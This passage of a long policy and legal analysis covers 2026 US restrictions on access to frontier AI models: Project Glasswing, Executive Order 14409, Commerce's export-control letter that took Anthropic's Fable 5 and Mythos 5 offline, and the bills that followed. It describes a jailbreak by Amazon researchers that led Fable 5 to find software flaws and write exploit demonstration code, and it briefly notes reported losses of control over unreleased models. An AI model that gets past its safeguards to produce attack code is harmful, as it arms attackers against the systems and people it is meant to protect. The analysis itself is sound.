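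It is unclear whether Commerce wanted the new rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale took this wording as a sign that the departments disagreed.

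### Anthropic picks the first users

In April 2026, Anthropic chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. No official had to approve the list, and none had formal power to remove a name from it. AI companies had made such decisions since at least 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, therefore treats the Mythos restrictions as the consolidation of an old practice.

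Glasswing soon became international. According to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, Anthropic planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), American officials thought some existing partners were too closely linked to China, and reportedly had a South Korean telecommunications company in mind. Their worry shows a weakness in leaving the choice of partners to a company. Anthropic can judge how well a partner protects its computers, but a government with intelligence agencies is better placed to know who else has influence over that partner.

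The company and the government were already on bad terms. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, after a dispute over the use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Meanwhile, the Atlantic Council pointed out, the Commerce Department still had its testing agreement with the company.

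### The three stages in Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 of June 2 sets up a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before a company releases a model "to other trusted partners", according to the text in the Federal Register. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release. A participating company would show its model first to the government, then to partners the two had selected together, and finally to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last, so a model could reach the public well over a month after the government first saw it. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*.

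The disclaimer in section 3(c) of the order means only that section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing. It does not guarantee that companies may release whatever they like, because section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including export controls.

The order gave the Commerce Department a minor role. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cyber-defence agency were to design the review and only had to consult Commerce. Ten days later, Commerce used its own powers to take a far more drastic step than any in the order.

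The government also wanted to use the models itself. The order told officials to help state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access where appropriate. Three days later, Trump directed the national security agencies to make the best models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Agencies that want to use a model have a reason to see it early, and that reason has little to do with whether the public should have it.

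### Fable 5 goes offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same model with different safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests related to hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no safeguards good enough for a public release.

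Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). Anthropic reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

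Lutnick's legal justification was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not describe the incident that prompted the letter. Most of what the public knows about the government's side comes from officials speaking to reporters. One senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The administration maintained that Amazon had raised a serious concern and Anthropic had not taken it seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

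Anthropic gave a different account that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. In later tests, it found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter making a similar point.

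Anthropic has the stronger technical argument. It named the models it tested, including some of its competitors' models, so other people can check its results. It also said that government testers at CAISI agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published evidence that the jailbreak exposed anything more dangerous. However, Anthropic finished much of this work after June 12. Officials who had just heard of a way around the safeguards on a three-day-old model could reasonably have wanted a pause while someone found out how much it exposed. Outsiders will find it very hard to judge whether the company was slow to help them.

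An export control was an odd way to get that pause, because the letter restricted only foreigners and a jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. The letter led to a general shutdown because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. If it had been able to, Americans would have kept access to the flawed model, and the company's own foreign engineers could not have worked on the repair.

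Lutnick did not need anyone else's consent. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The Energy Secretary, by comparison, cannot let an American company give reactor advice to Saudi Arabia unless the State Department agrees. Members of the House wrote to Commerce on June 18 to ask which laws and procedures it had used, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). (A customer with employees in Canada sued, and the next section deals with whether the letter was legal.)

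### How the models came back

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26 he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The permission also covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline.

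The more dangerous version, Mythos 5, therefore returned first. That order is understandable, because Mythos 5 had a short list of known users whose access the company could end, while Fable 5 was open to hundreds of millions of people. But this staged approach began only after the public had had access to the model for three days.

On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). According to the Atlantic Council's account of his letter, Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations.

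Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer and friendlier in tone. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to warn them quickly of serious jailbreaks. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to work on a voluntary industry-wide standard. It described these commitments as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, and called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

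It also trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding. If Anthropic is right that the technique only helped with routine defensive work, the classifier has made the model less useful while adding very little safety.

Commerce withdrew its order but kept much of the control the order had given it. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to share Mythos 5, but it had agreed to share the model only with approved organisations, and Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement. The two sides negotiated this in private. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains many of its restrictions in the Federal Register, but here it gave other companies no public guidance on what would trigger a letter or how to get one withdrawn.

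The lack of an agreed way to judge a jailbreak had made the dispute worse. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which would score each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

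Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first point because weaker models could do the same things. A scale like this could help officials decide when to act, but it would be better if companies that want to release their models didn't write it alone.

### OpenAI waits for approval

OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, after sharing its partners' names with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

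OpenAI's delay was shorter than Anthropic's and did much less damage, because no customer lost a model they already relied on. But a request is harder to challenge than an order. Anthropic could point to a letter, a cited law and a list of exempted organisations, whereas OpenAI had agreed to wait, so there was no decision to appeal and no fixed end date.

In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government was now deciding which organisations got early access to models from both companies (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The two sources said that Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, both needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House responded that participation was voluntary.

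Both statements could be true, because a company may be free to stay out of the programme and still need approval for its partners once it joins. The order provides for companies to "collaborate" with the government in choosing partners, so some official role was to be expected. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, calls the result in effect a licensing system. That seems a fair description of June and July, when two leading companies waited for the administration's agreement before a general release.

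Early access also gives partners a commercial advantage, because a bank or software company can repair its systems before its competitors know what to look for. De Mooy estimated in August that about 100 organisations had access, and noted that nobody had published the criteria for joining them. Smaller firms, researchers and charities have little chance of negotiating a place. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving early access to one political party's national committee and refusing it to the other. No published rule forbids this, though the Center offers no evidence that anything like it has happened.

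### The framework that only some companies have read

Order 14409 required a voluntary framework by August 1. At the start of that month, a White House official confirmed that it was finished and that the administration would discuss it with industry at a Tuesday meeting, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official would not say what was in the framework.

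The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) repeats some details that were leaked to Axios. The government examines the models in secure computing environments, and its testing process is classified. During the 30 days, the company's own employees can make only limited use of the new model. If this is accurate, a review could slow a company's research as well as its sales, since AI companies use their newest models to help build the next ones.

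There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, because a company could train a model to pass a test it had seen in advance, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help an attacker. These reasons do not justify hiding the whole framework. De Mooy cites encryption export rules, which for decades stated which key lengths needed a licence while officials kept their assessment methods classified. A developer could tell whether the rules applied without learning how the government broke codes.

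The secrecy also favours the companies that have seen the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the large companies had read the framework, open-source developers had mostly been left out, and a coalition from the left and right wanted it published. De Mooy also mentions reports that the administration told CAISI, days after Trump signed the order, to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI's view of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 became public that summer, so any such instruction cannot have covered everything.

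If VandeHei is right that the administration has rejected or pulled back unreleased models, somebody in the executive branch has a veto that the order did not create, and Congress has no guaranteed way to learn when they use it.

### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to monitor them for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

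The accord is two pages long and creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. He said this in the same year that his Commerce Secretary had forced a company to withdraw its best models, but the two policies deal with different matters. The accord covers how a company manages a model's risks and does not settle who may use the model. The auditors report to the company's board rather than to the government or Congress.

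The White House added deadlines on December 3, saying that the six companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to hire auditors a month before they know what those standards are. An auditor with full access could still provide useful independent judgement, especially if it were free to publish its findings.

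### Which allies have had access?

Before June 12, American companies decided which foreign governments could use their most capable models. Anthropic had Britain's AI Security Institute test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. The European Commission had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, and on July 1 it was still hoping to get Mythos through Glasswing. Some governments used less restricted models. The Canadian province of Alberta, for example, has used Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models since 2025 to find and fix weaknesses in its systems. The June letter did not affect those models.

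The letter's stated concern was military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but officials from close allies such as Britain needed a licence too. The 2025 rule, by contrast, had distinguished between countries. When Lutnick let Mythos 5 return on June 26, he exempted only American institutions, and Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting when he lifted the controls four days later. The company said it was working with the government to restore their access.

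Allies had few ways to influence these decisions. European leaders met Trump and the heads of the AI companies at the G7 summit in France that month, but they did not discuss the directive, according to RUSI. In the last week of June the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI, while the United States was still restricting their access to the models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

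The AI Act lets the European Union's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. These powers help European officials check a model for risks, but do not give them the right to use Mythos 5 to defend their own networks.

Some countries are responding much as Britain did after 1946, by trying to build their own technology. A group of British companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and the European Commission has proposed new support for home-grown AI. Building a frontier model is slow and expensive, so many governments may rely on open-weight models instead, and several of the best are Chinese. A.J. Bhadelia of the AI company Cohere said the mood among governments is to work with the United States where they can and "build around" what they can't.

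As of December 2026, foreign governments can use Anthropic's public models on much the same terms as any other customer. Access to the versions with fewer safeguards is more limited, because the June settlement confined Mythos 5 to approved American organisations and left Anthropic and the government to work out any wider access. In mid-October Conner still listed as an open question whether the unpublished August framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. No ally has a public agreement for frontier AI comparable to the one Britain got for weapon designs in 1958.

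## Did the law allow the government to cut off access to AI models?

In June 2026, Commerce probably lacked the power to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's models over the internet. It had a much stronger claim to authority over the models' weights, which ordinary users never receive, and a possible claim over some of the models' answers. Anthropic obeyed Commerce's letter anyway, and the only customer that sued dropped its case before a judge could rule.

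Commerce regularly sends is-informed letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick's letter was far broader, covering every foreign person in the world. The legal definition of a foreign person excludes permanent residents and some refugees, so a green-card holder could have kept access if Anthropic had been able to sort its users.

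### The two stated grounds

Lutnick relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The relevant part, section 4817 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021), lets the Commerce Secretary control exports of "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls, such as telling a company that it needs a licence. But it applies only to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several departments. Those departments must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would work, and give the public a chance to comment.

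Nothing public suggests that the government had done this for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were three days old, or for a wider class of models that included them. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process. The law allows interim controls on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) requires the comment period, so the wording favors requiring comment first. Lutnick could reply that this makes interim controls of little use, but they would still be useful while officials wrote a full regulation for a technology they had already identified.

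His other ground was a Commerce regulation on military intelligence, 15 C.F.R. 744.22. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the department require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that they will end up with certain military intelligence services. It names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers countries such as Iran and North Korea. It does not require public comment or review by other departments, so Kessler's statement to Congress that the law required no interagency review fits this regulation better than it fits section 4817.

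The best argument for a worldwide restriction is that a Russian officer could use a British company's account, and Anthropic had no quick way to find out. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown accepted that public evidence of the models' hacking ability supported Lutnick's concern. But it found no precedent for using this regulation against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

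The restriction was so broad that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Under the regulation, Commerce also presumes that it will deny a licence, which is sensible when the applicant is Russian military intelligence but strange when it is an ally's safety testers.

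Congress had little warning. The president must notify two committees before amending the export regulations, but a letter to one company does not amend them. The Commerce Department has to report to Congress on its use of section 4817 only once every 180 days.

### What would Anthropic have exported?

Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting, re-exporting or transferring something. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines exports to include sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The bureau's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as an inspection that "reveals" technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of it. A company therefore releases secret source code if it lets a foreign engineer in San Francisco read it, but not if the engineer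 only sees the locked computer that stores it.

**The weights.** Sending the weights to a server abroad would be an ordinary export. Letting a foreign employee in the United States copy them is probably a deemed export, and Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to the weights. However, the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read. Weights are even harder to read, so the exclusion might cover them too. But Commerce classed them as technology when it put them on its control list in January 2025, which supports its position.

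That 2025 control was still legally in force in June 2026, although several commentators assumed that Trump's officials had repealed it. Lutnick did not use it. It would have affected some of Anthropic's staff but no ordinary customers.

The Act defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". Rozenshtein suggests that this could cover a model's answer if it helps someone develop or use hacking tools that the export rules already control. A working exploit might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that this theory avoids the argument about release, since the user has clearly received the answer.

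But most answers have nothing to do with hacking. Commerce would need to identify the controlled items that the dangerous answers help with, and Lutnick's letter named none. Because he restricted the models as a whole, he would have to defend a ban on all answers as a precaution against a few dangerous ones. That defence depends on how well Anthropic's filters worked, which the two sides disputed. If the filters stopped nearly all dangerous answers, a ban on all answers is hard to justify.

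**Hosted access.** Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Many companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the department's website when Mayer Brown wrote about the letter. In a 2016 rule, Commerce added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. A Fable user never sees the weights or the code, and if the user is abroad, only the answer crosses the border.

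Commerce can reply that its regulations limit how far anyone may rely on advisory opinions. It can also point out that the Act's definition of exports "includes" sending an item abroad and releasing technology to a foreign person, which leaves room for other acts. But the department's own regulation lists what an export "means", and remote use is not on the list. By its own terms, the regulation sets out how much of its legal authority Commerce has chosen to use. Even if Congress had given Commerce power over remote access, the department had not yet used that power by regulation when Lutnick wrote his letter.

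### Can users copy a model by asking it questions?

A company can train its own model on another model's answers, a method known as distillation. This requires a very large number of answers, but the new model can gain many of the original's abilities. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have done this to its models. Commerce could therefore argue that access to a model gives a determined user much of what the weights would provide.

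*Harvard Law Review*'s essay compares distilling a model with reverse-engineering ordinary software. With enough work, a skilled programmer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one. The comparison works best for foreigners inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is still an export. For users abroad, the simpler argument is that the model has not left the country.

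Distillation is a good reason to worry about foreign access, but it does not justify a ban on everyone. A Canadian programmer who asks for help with a few files cannot copy Fable that way. Limiting bulk use, or banning accounts that look like part of a copying operation, would prevent distillation much more directly.

Commerce also had a rule that better fit the danger Lutnick described. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*, the department can restrict specific activities by Americans that involve foreign military intelligence, even if the items are not subject to the export regulations. It could perhaps have used this rule to forbid Anthropic to serve Russian military intelligence, without calling the service an export. The rule would not have covered an ordinary customer in Toronto.

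### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to items covered by the export rules. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that the department lacked this power, since Congress would have little reason to grant a power it already had.

The bill is only moderate evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt about existing law, and a House vote in 2026 shows little about what Congress meant in 2018. It counts for more because it matches what Commerce had been telling companies for years. Even if the bill became law, Commerce would have to show that the model itself was subject to the export rules.

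### Why no court ruled

Anthropic was the obvious company to challenge the letter, but defying it would have been very risky. Commerce can fine a company $300,000 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. If each foreign user counted as one violation, 10,000 users could have cost Anthropic $3 billion. A person who deliberately breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company had also filed confidentially a few weeks earlier to go public, so it had a strong reason to settle quickly.

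One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada, who lost access to Fable 5. On June 23 Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, and said it would also seek an order suspending the directive during the case. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

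Legion argued that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the emergency economic powers law and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Administrative Procedure Act argument faced a serious obstacle because that law normally lets people challenge an agency's decision in court, but Congress exempted most export-control decisions from it. Judges can still hear claims that an official violated the Constitution or went wholly beyond a statute, though the latter rarely succeed.

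Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Legion might have argued that the court should still decide the case, as courts sometimes do when a dispute is likely to recur and too brief to litigate before it ends. But Legion was a small company, and once its developers had their tools back, it had little reason to keep paying for a test case.

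Commerce kept its legal theory. When Lutnick relaxed the controls on June 26, he still described access to Mythos 5 in terms of exports and deemed exports, Axios reported. He or a successor could send another letter based on the same theory and again withdraw it before a judge ruled.

### Are weights speech?

A clearer statute would still have to respect the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedent comes from the 1990s, when export rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court agreed with him that source code is speech. The appeal judges declined to extend that ruling to object code, because it gives instructions to a machine rather than a person. The Supreme Court never ruled on the dispute, so other courts do not have to follow these decisions.

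*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The conclusion about weights seems right for a company that keeps them secret, but it is less clear for researchers who publish weights for others to study. Those researchers are communicating with other people, even if those people need a computer to make sense of the file.

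The models' answers probably have more protection. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment covers text that a person uses a model to create, but doesn't give the model itself a right to speak. Lutnick's letter stopped much lawful writing and programming along with any exploits. Courts are more willing to accept a licensing system for speech if officials must decide quickly and applicants can soon get before a judge. His letter applied "until further notice", and the usual way to challenge it in court was unavailable, so it would probably be hard to defend if a judge treated it as a restriction on speech.

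In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Those protections would also help companies in disputes unrelated to speech, such as whether a jailbreak is serious.

Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which the president generally cannot block under emergency economic powers. Congress wrote the same limit into sections 4813 and 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, although *Harvard Law Review*'s essay treats export law as lacking it. No court has decided whether a chatbot's answers count as informational materials. Commerce's list of exempt materials, which includes newspapers, sheet music and children's painting books, was evidently not written with AI in mind.

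### Publishing the weights

Commerce's rules generally do not apply to technology or software that someone has made available to the public without restricting its further spread. Posting it on a public website is enough. Open weights therefore fall outside these controls once they are online.

The essay in *Harvard Law Review* suggests that Anthropic might have used this exception because Fable was so widely available. That seems doubtful, because subscribers never had a copy of the model and could share only its answers.

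Lutnick's reading of the law has a perverse result when combined with the publication exception. Anthropic needed a licence to let a Canadian ask Fable a question, but apparently would not have needed one if it had already put the weights online for everyone, including Russian military intelligence. Commerce could try to stop a company from publishing, since unpublished weights are still subject to the rules, but a court might well treat that as censorship.

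The department has narrowed the publication exception before. Its rules still cover some published encryption software and files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. It could extend them to published model weights. This might deter American companies from publishing dangerous models, but it would do little about Chinese ones.

### Did Congress speak clearly enough?

Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that, because of this doctrine, the government would need a new statute to license AI models generally. The June letter led Anthropic, a company valued at more than $900 billion, to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people. A judge could easily consider the power to cause such a withdrawal a major one.

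Commerce would answer that Congress clearly authorised controls on emerging technology and letters to individual companies, and that judges usually give the executive more freedom on national security. This is a reasonable defence of a control on sending weights abroad, but it is much less convincing for hosted access, because Congress did not mention remote use.

The Act's statement of policy also makes a broad reading harder to defend. It allows export controls only after "full consideration" of their economic effects and only as far as necessary, and it requires a "transparent, predictable, and timely" system. An order that gives a company about 90 minutes to comply is hard to reconcile with these aims, though courts may be reluctant to enforce them directly because they are so general.

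### Does the Atomic Energy Act already cover some models?

The Atomic Energy Act avoids many of these problems. The government does not have to prove an export, and the Act restricts sharing with unauthorised Americans as well as foreigners. The Export Control Reform Act expressly preserves the president's powers under the Atomic Energy Act. But the Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information, so it could not have justified a letter about hacking.

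Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model may communicate Restricted Data if it tells a user how to build a nuclear weapon, even if it worked out the design from public sources. They suggest that if a company can reliably filter a hosted model's answers, perhaps only the answers are born secret. But if an open model's weights contain a design that users can retrieve, the weights themselves may be born secret, because nobody can filter them after release. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a company from publishing them.

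Their reading fits the text of the Act, which makes no exception for data that a machine produces. A prosecution would be harder, because it would depend on the company's state of mind. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a company's own public warnings about nuclear risks could help prove that it had reason to expect harm. They note that the judge in the *Progressive* case seemed to infer the publisher's state of mind from the danger of the information. If other courts did the same, companies would have a reason to stop testing for nuclear risks or to keep quiet about what they found.

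The Energy Department would also find it awkward to enforce the Act. Most people at an AI company are not cleared to see weapon designs, so they cannot tell whether their model's answer is a real secret or a mistake. If officials told the company which answers to block, they would confirm which designs work, much as Kissinger's "negative guidance" would have done for France.

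## How should control over model weights be divided?

Congress could settle the doubts about Commerce's powers by passing a new law, and by December 2026 its members had proposed several. Most of the bills deal with when an official may stop a company from offering a dangerous model. They deal much less with who may hold a copy of the weights, although that decision is harder to reverse. The argument over the bills is mostly about whom to trust: the developers, the executive, an expert agency, or an official who can act only for a limited time under rules Congress has written.

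### Trust the developers

Developers know their models best and can act within hours on what they learn. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before the government had any procedure for doing so. A company that sells access to a model also has a strong commercial reason to guard the weights, because a competitor with a copy could sell the same service without paying for the training. This brings the company's interests closer to the public's on guarding weights than on most safety questions. Leaving release decisions to developers also prevents officials from using those decisions against a company they dislike.

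President Trump often takes this side in public. In September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies supported a slowdown, he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

But a company does not bear all the harm that a theft would cause. If criminals use stolen weights to attack a hospital, the hospital suffers the damage, so the company will probably spend less on security than the public would want. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He suggests that Congress require the companies to fix this before they train more powerful models. The argument from self-interest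 fails completely for a company whose business is to publish its weights.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told the Senate in September that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. This is a serious problem for a voluntary system, because outsiders can correct the system only if they know when it has failed. Even Anthropic has drafted a bill that would legally bind the company.

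### Trust the executive to act fast

A dangerous model can do harm within hours, and only the executive has both intelligence agencies and the authority to act on what they find. The need for speed is a good reason to let one person stop a model, but a much weaker reason to let one person approve its release.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argued in August that Congress should pass an emergency power that year because closed models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Another supporter compared the power to brakes, which let people drive fast. Customers may well trust an AI agent with more important work if somebody can reliably switch it off.

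Foreign buyers will trust American AI less if they cannot tell when someone will shut it off. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado points out that British hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline in June. She thinks foreign buyers learned that the US government can cut off American AI without warning, which helps Chinese companies because American officials cannot recall their open-weight models. A shutdown is therefore harder to reverse than it looks. Anthropic's model came back after nineteen days, but some customers may have started designing their systems to work without it.

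The Center for American Progress worries more about favouritism. It imagines a president blocking one company's model while approving a competitor's because his family has invested in the competitor. There is no evidence that this has happened with a model. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating a possible conflict of interest over chips. They are examining whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about a company suspected of diverting chips to China. They have not established that the holdings influenced him.

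### Trust an expert agency with published standards

If an agency publishes its standards, a company can find out, before spending billions of dollars on training, what it will have to prove. If the same staff test every company's models, they can also tell whether a jailbreak exposes something new. Officials and Anthropic argued about that question in June and had no agreed way to settle it.

Three House members have built a bill around this idea. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said "No industry gets to police itself" when she announced the SAFE AI Act in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary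 could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring a licence for each advanced model, but independent organisations would do the testing.

The most drastic version would license companies as well as models. Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington has proposed that Congress approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more and review that approval every ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Congress would probably struggle to judge a company's model security this way, since it would be voting on the whole company once a decade.

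Agencies take time to set up. Most of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would start 18 months after it became law, and companies would have replaced today's models several times by then. An agency also needs independence, but the bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports. Congress abolished the AEC partly because it had a similar conflict, as both promoter and regulator of nuclear power.

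### Trust an official for a limited time

The Center for American Progress accepts that the president may need a "clear temporary ability" to restrict a model. It wants Congress to make any such restriction subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override, whichever legal power the president uses.

This approach separates the decision to stop a model from the decision to keep it stopped. An official can act on little evidence at first, when nobody has had time to collect more, but needs a stronger justification the longer the restriction lasts. The company gets a written reason and an end date for the restriction. The end date matters most when the official is wrong, because officials are usually slow to admit mistakes.

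The power to override a restriction would give Congress only limited control, because the president could veto the override. Congress would have more control if each restriction expired after a few months unless Congress passed a law to extend it.

### What the bills would do

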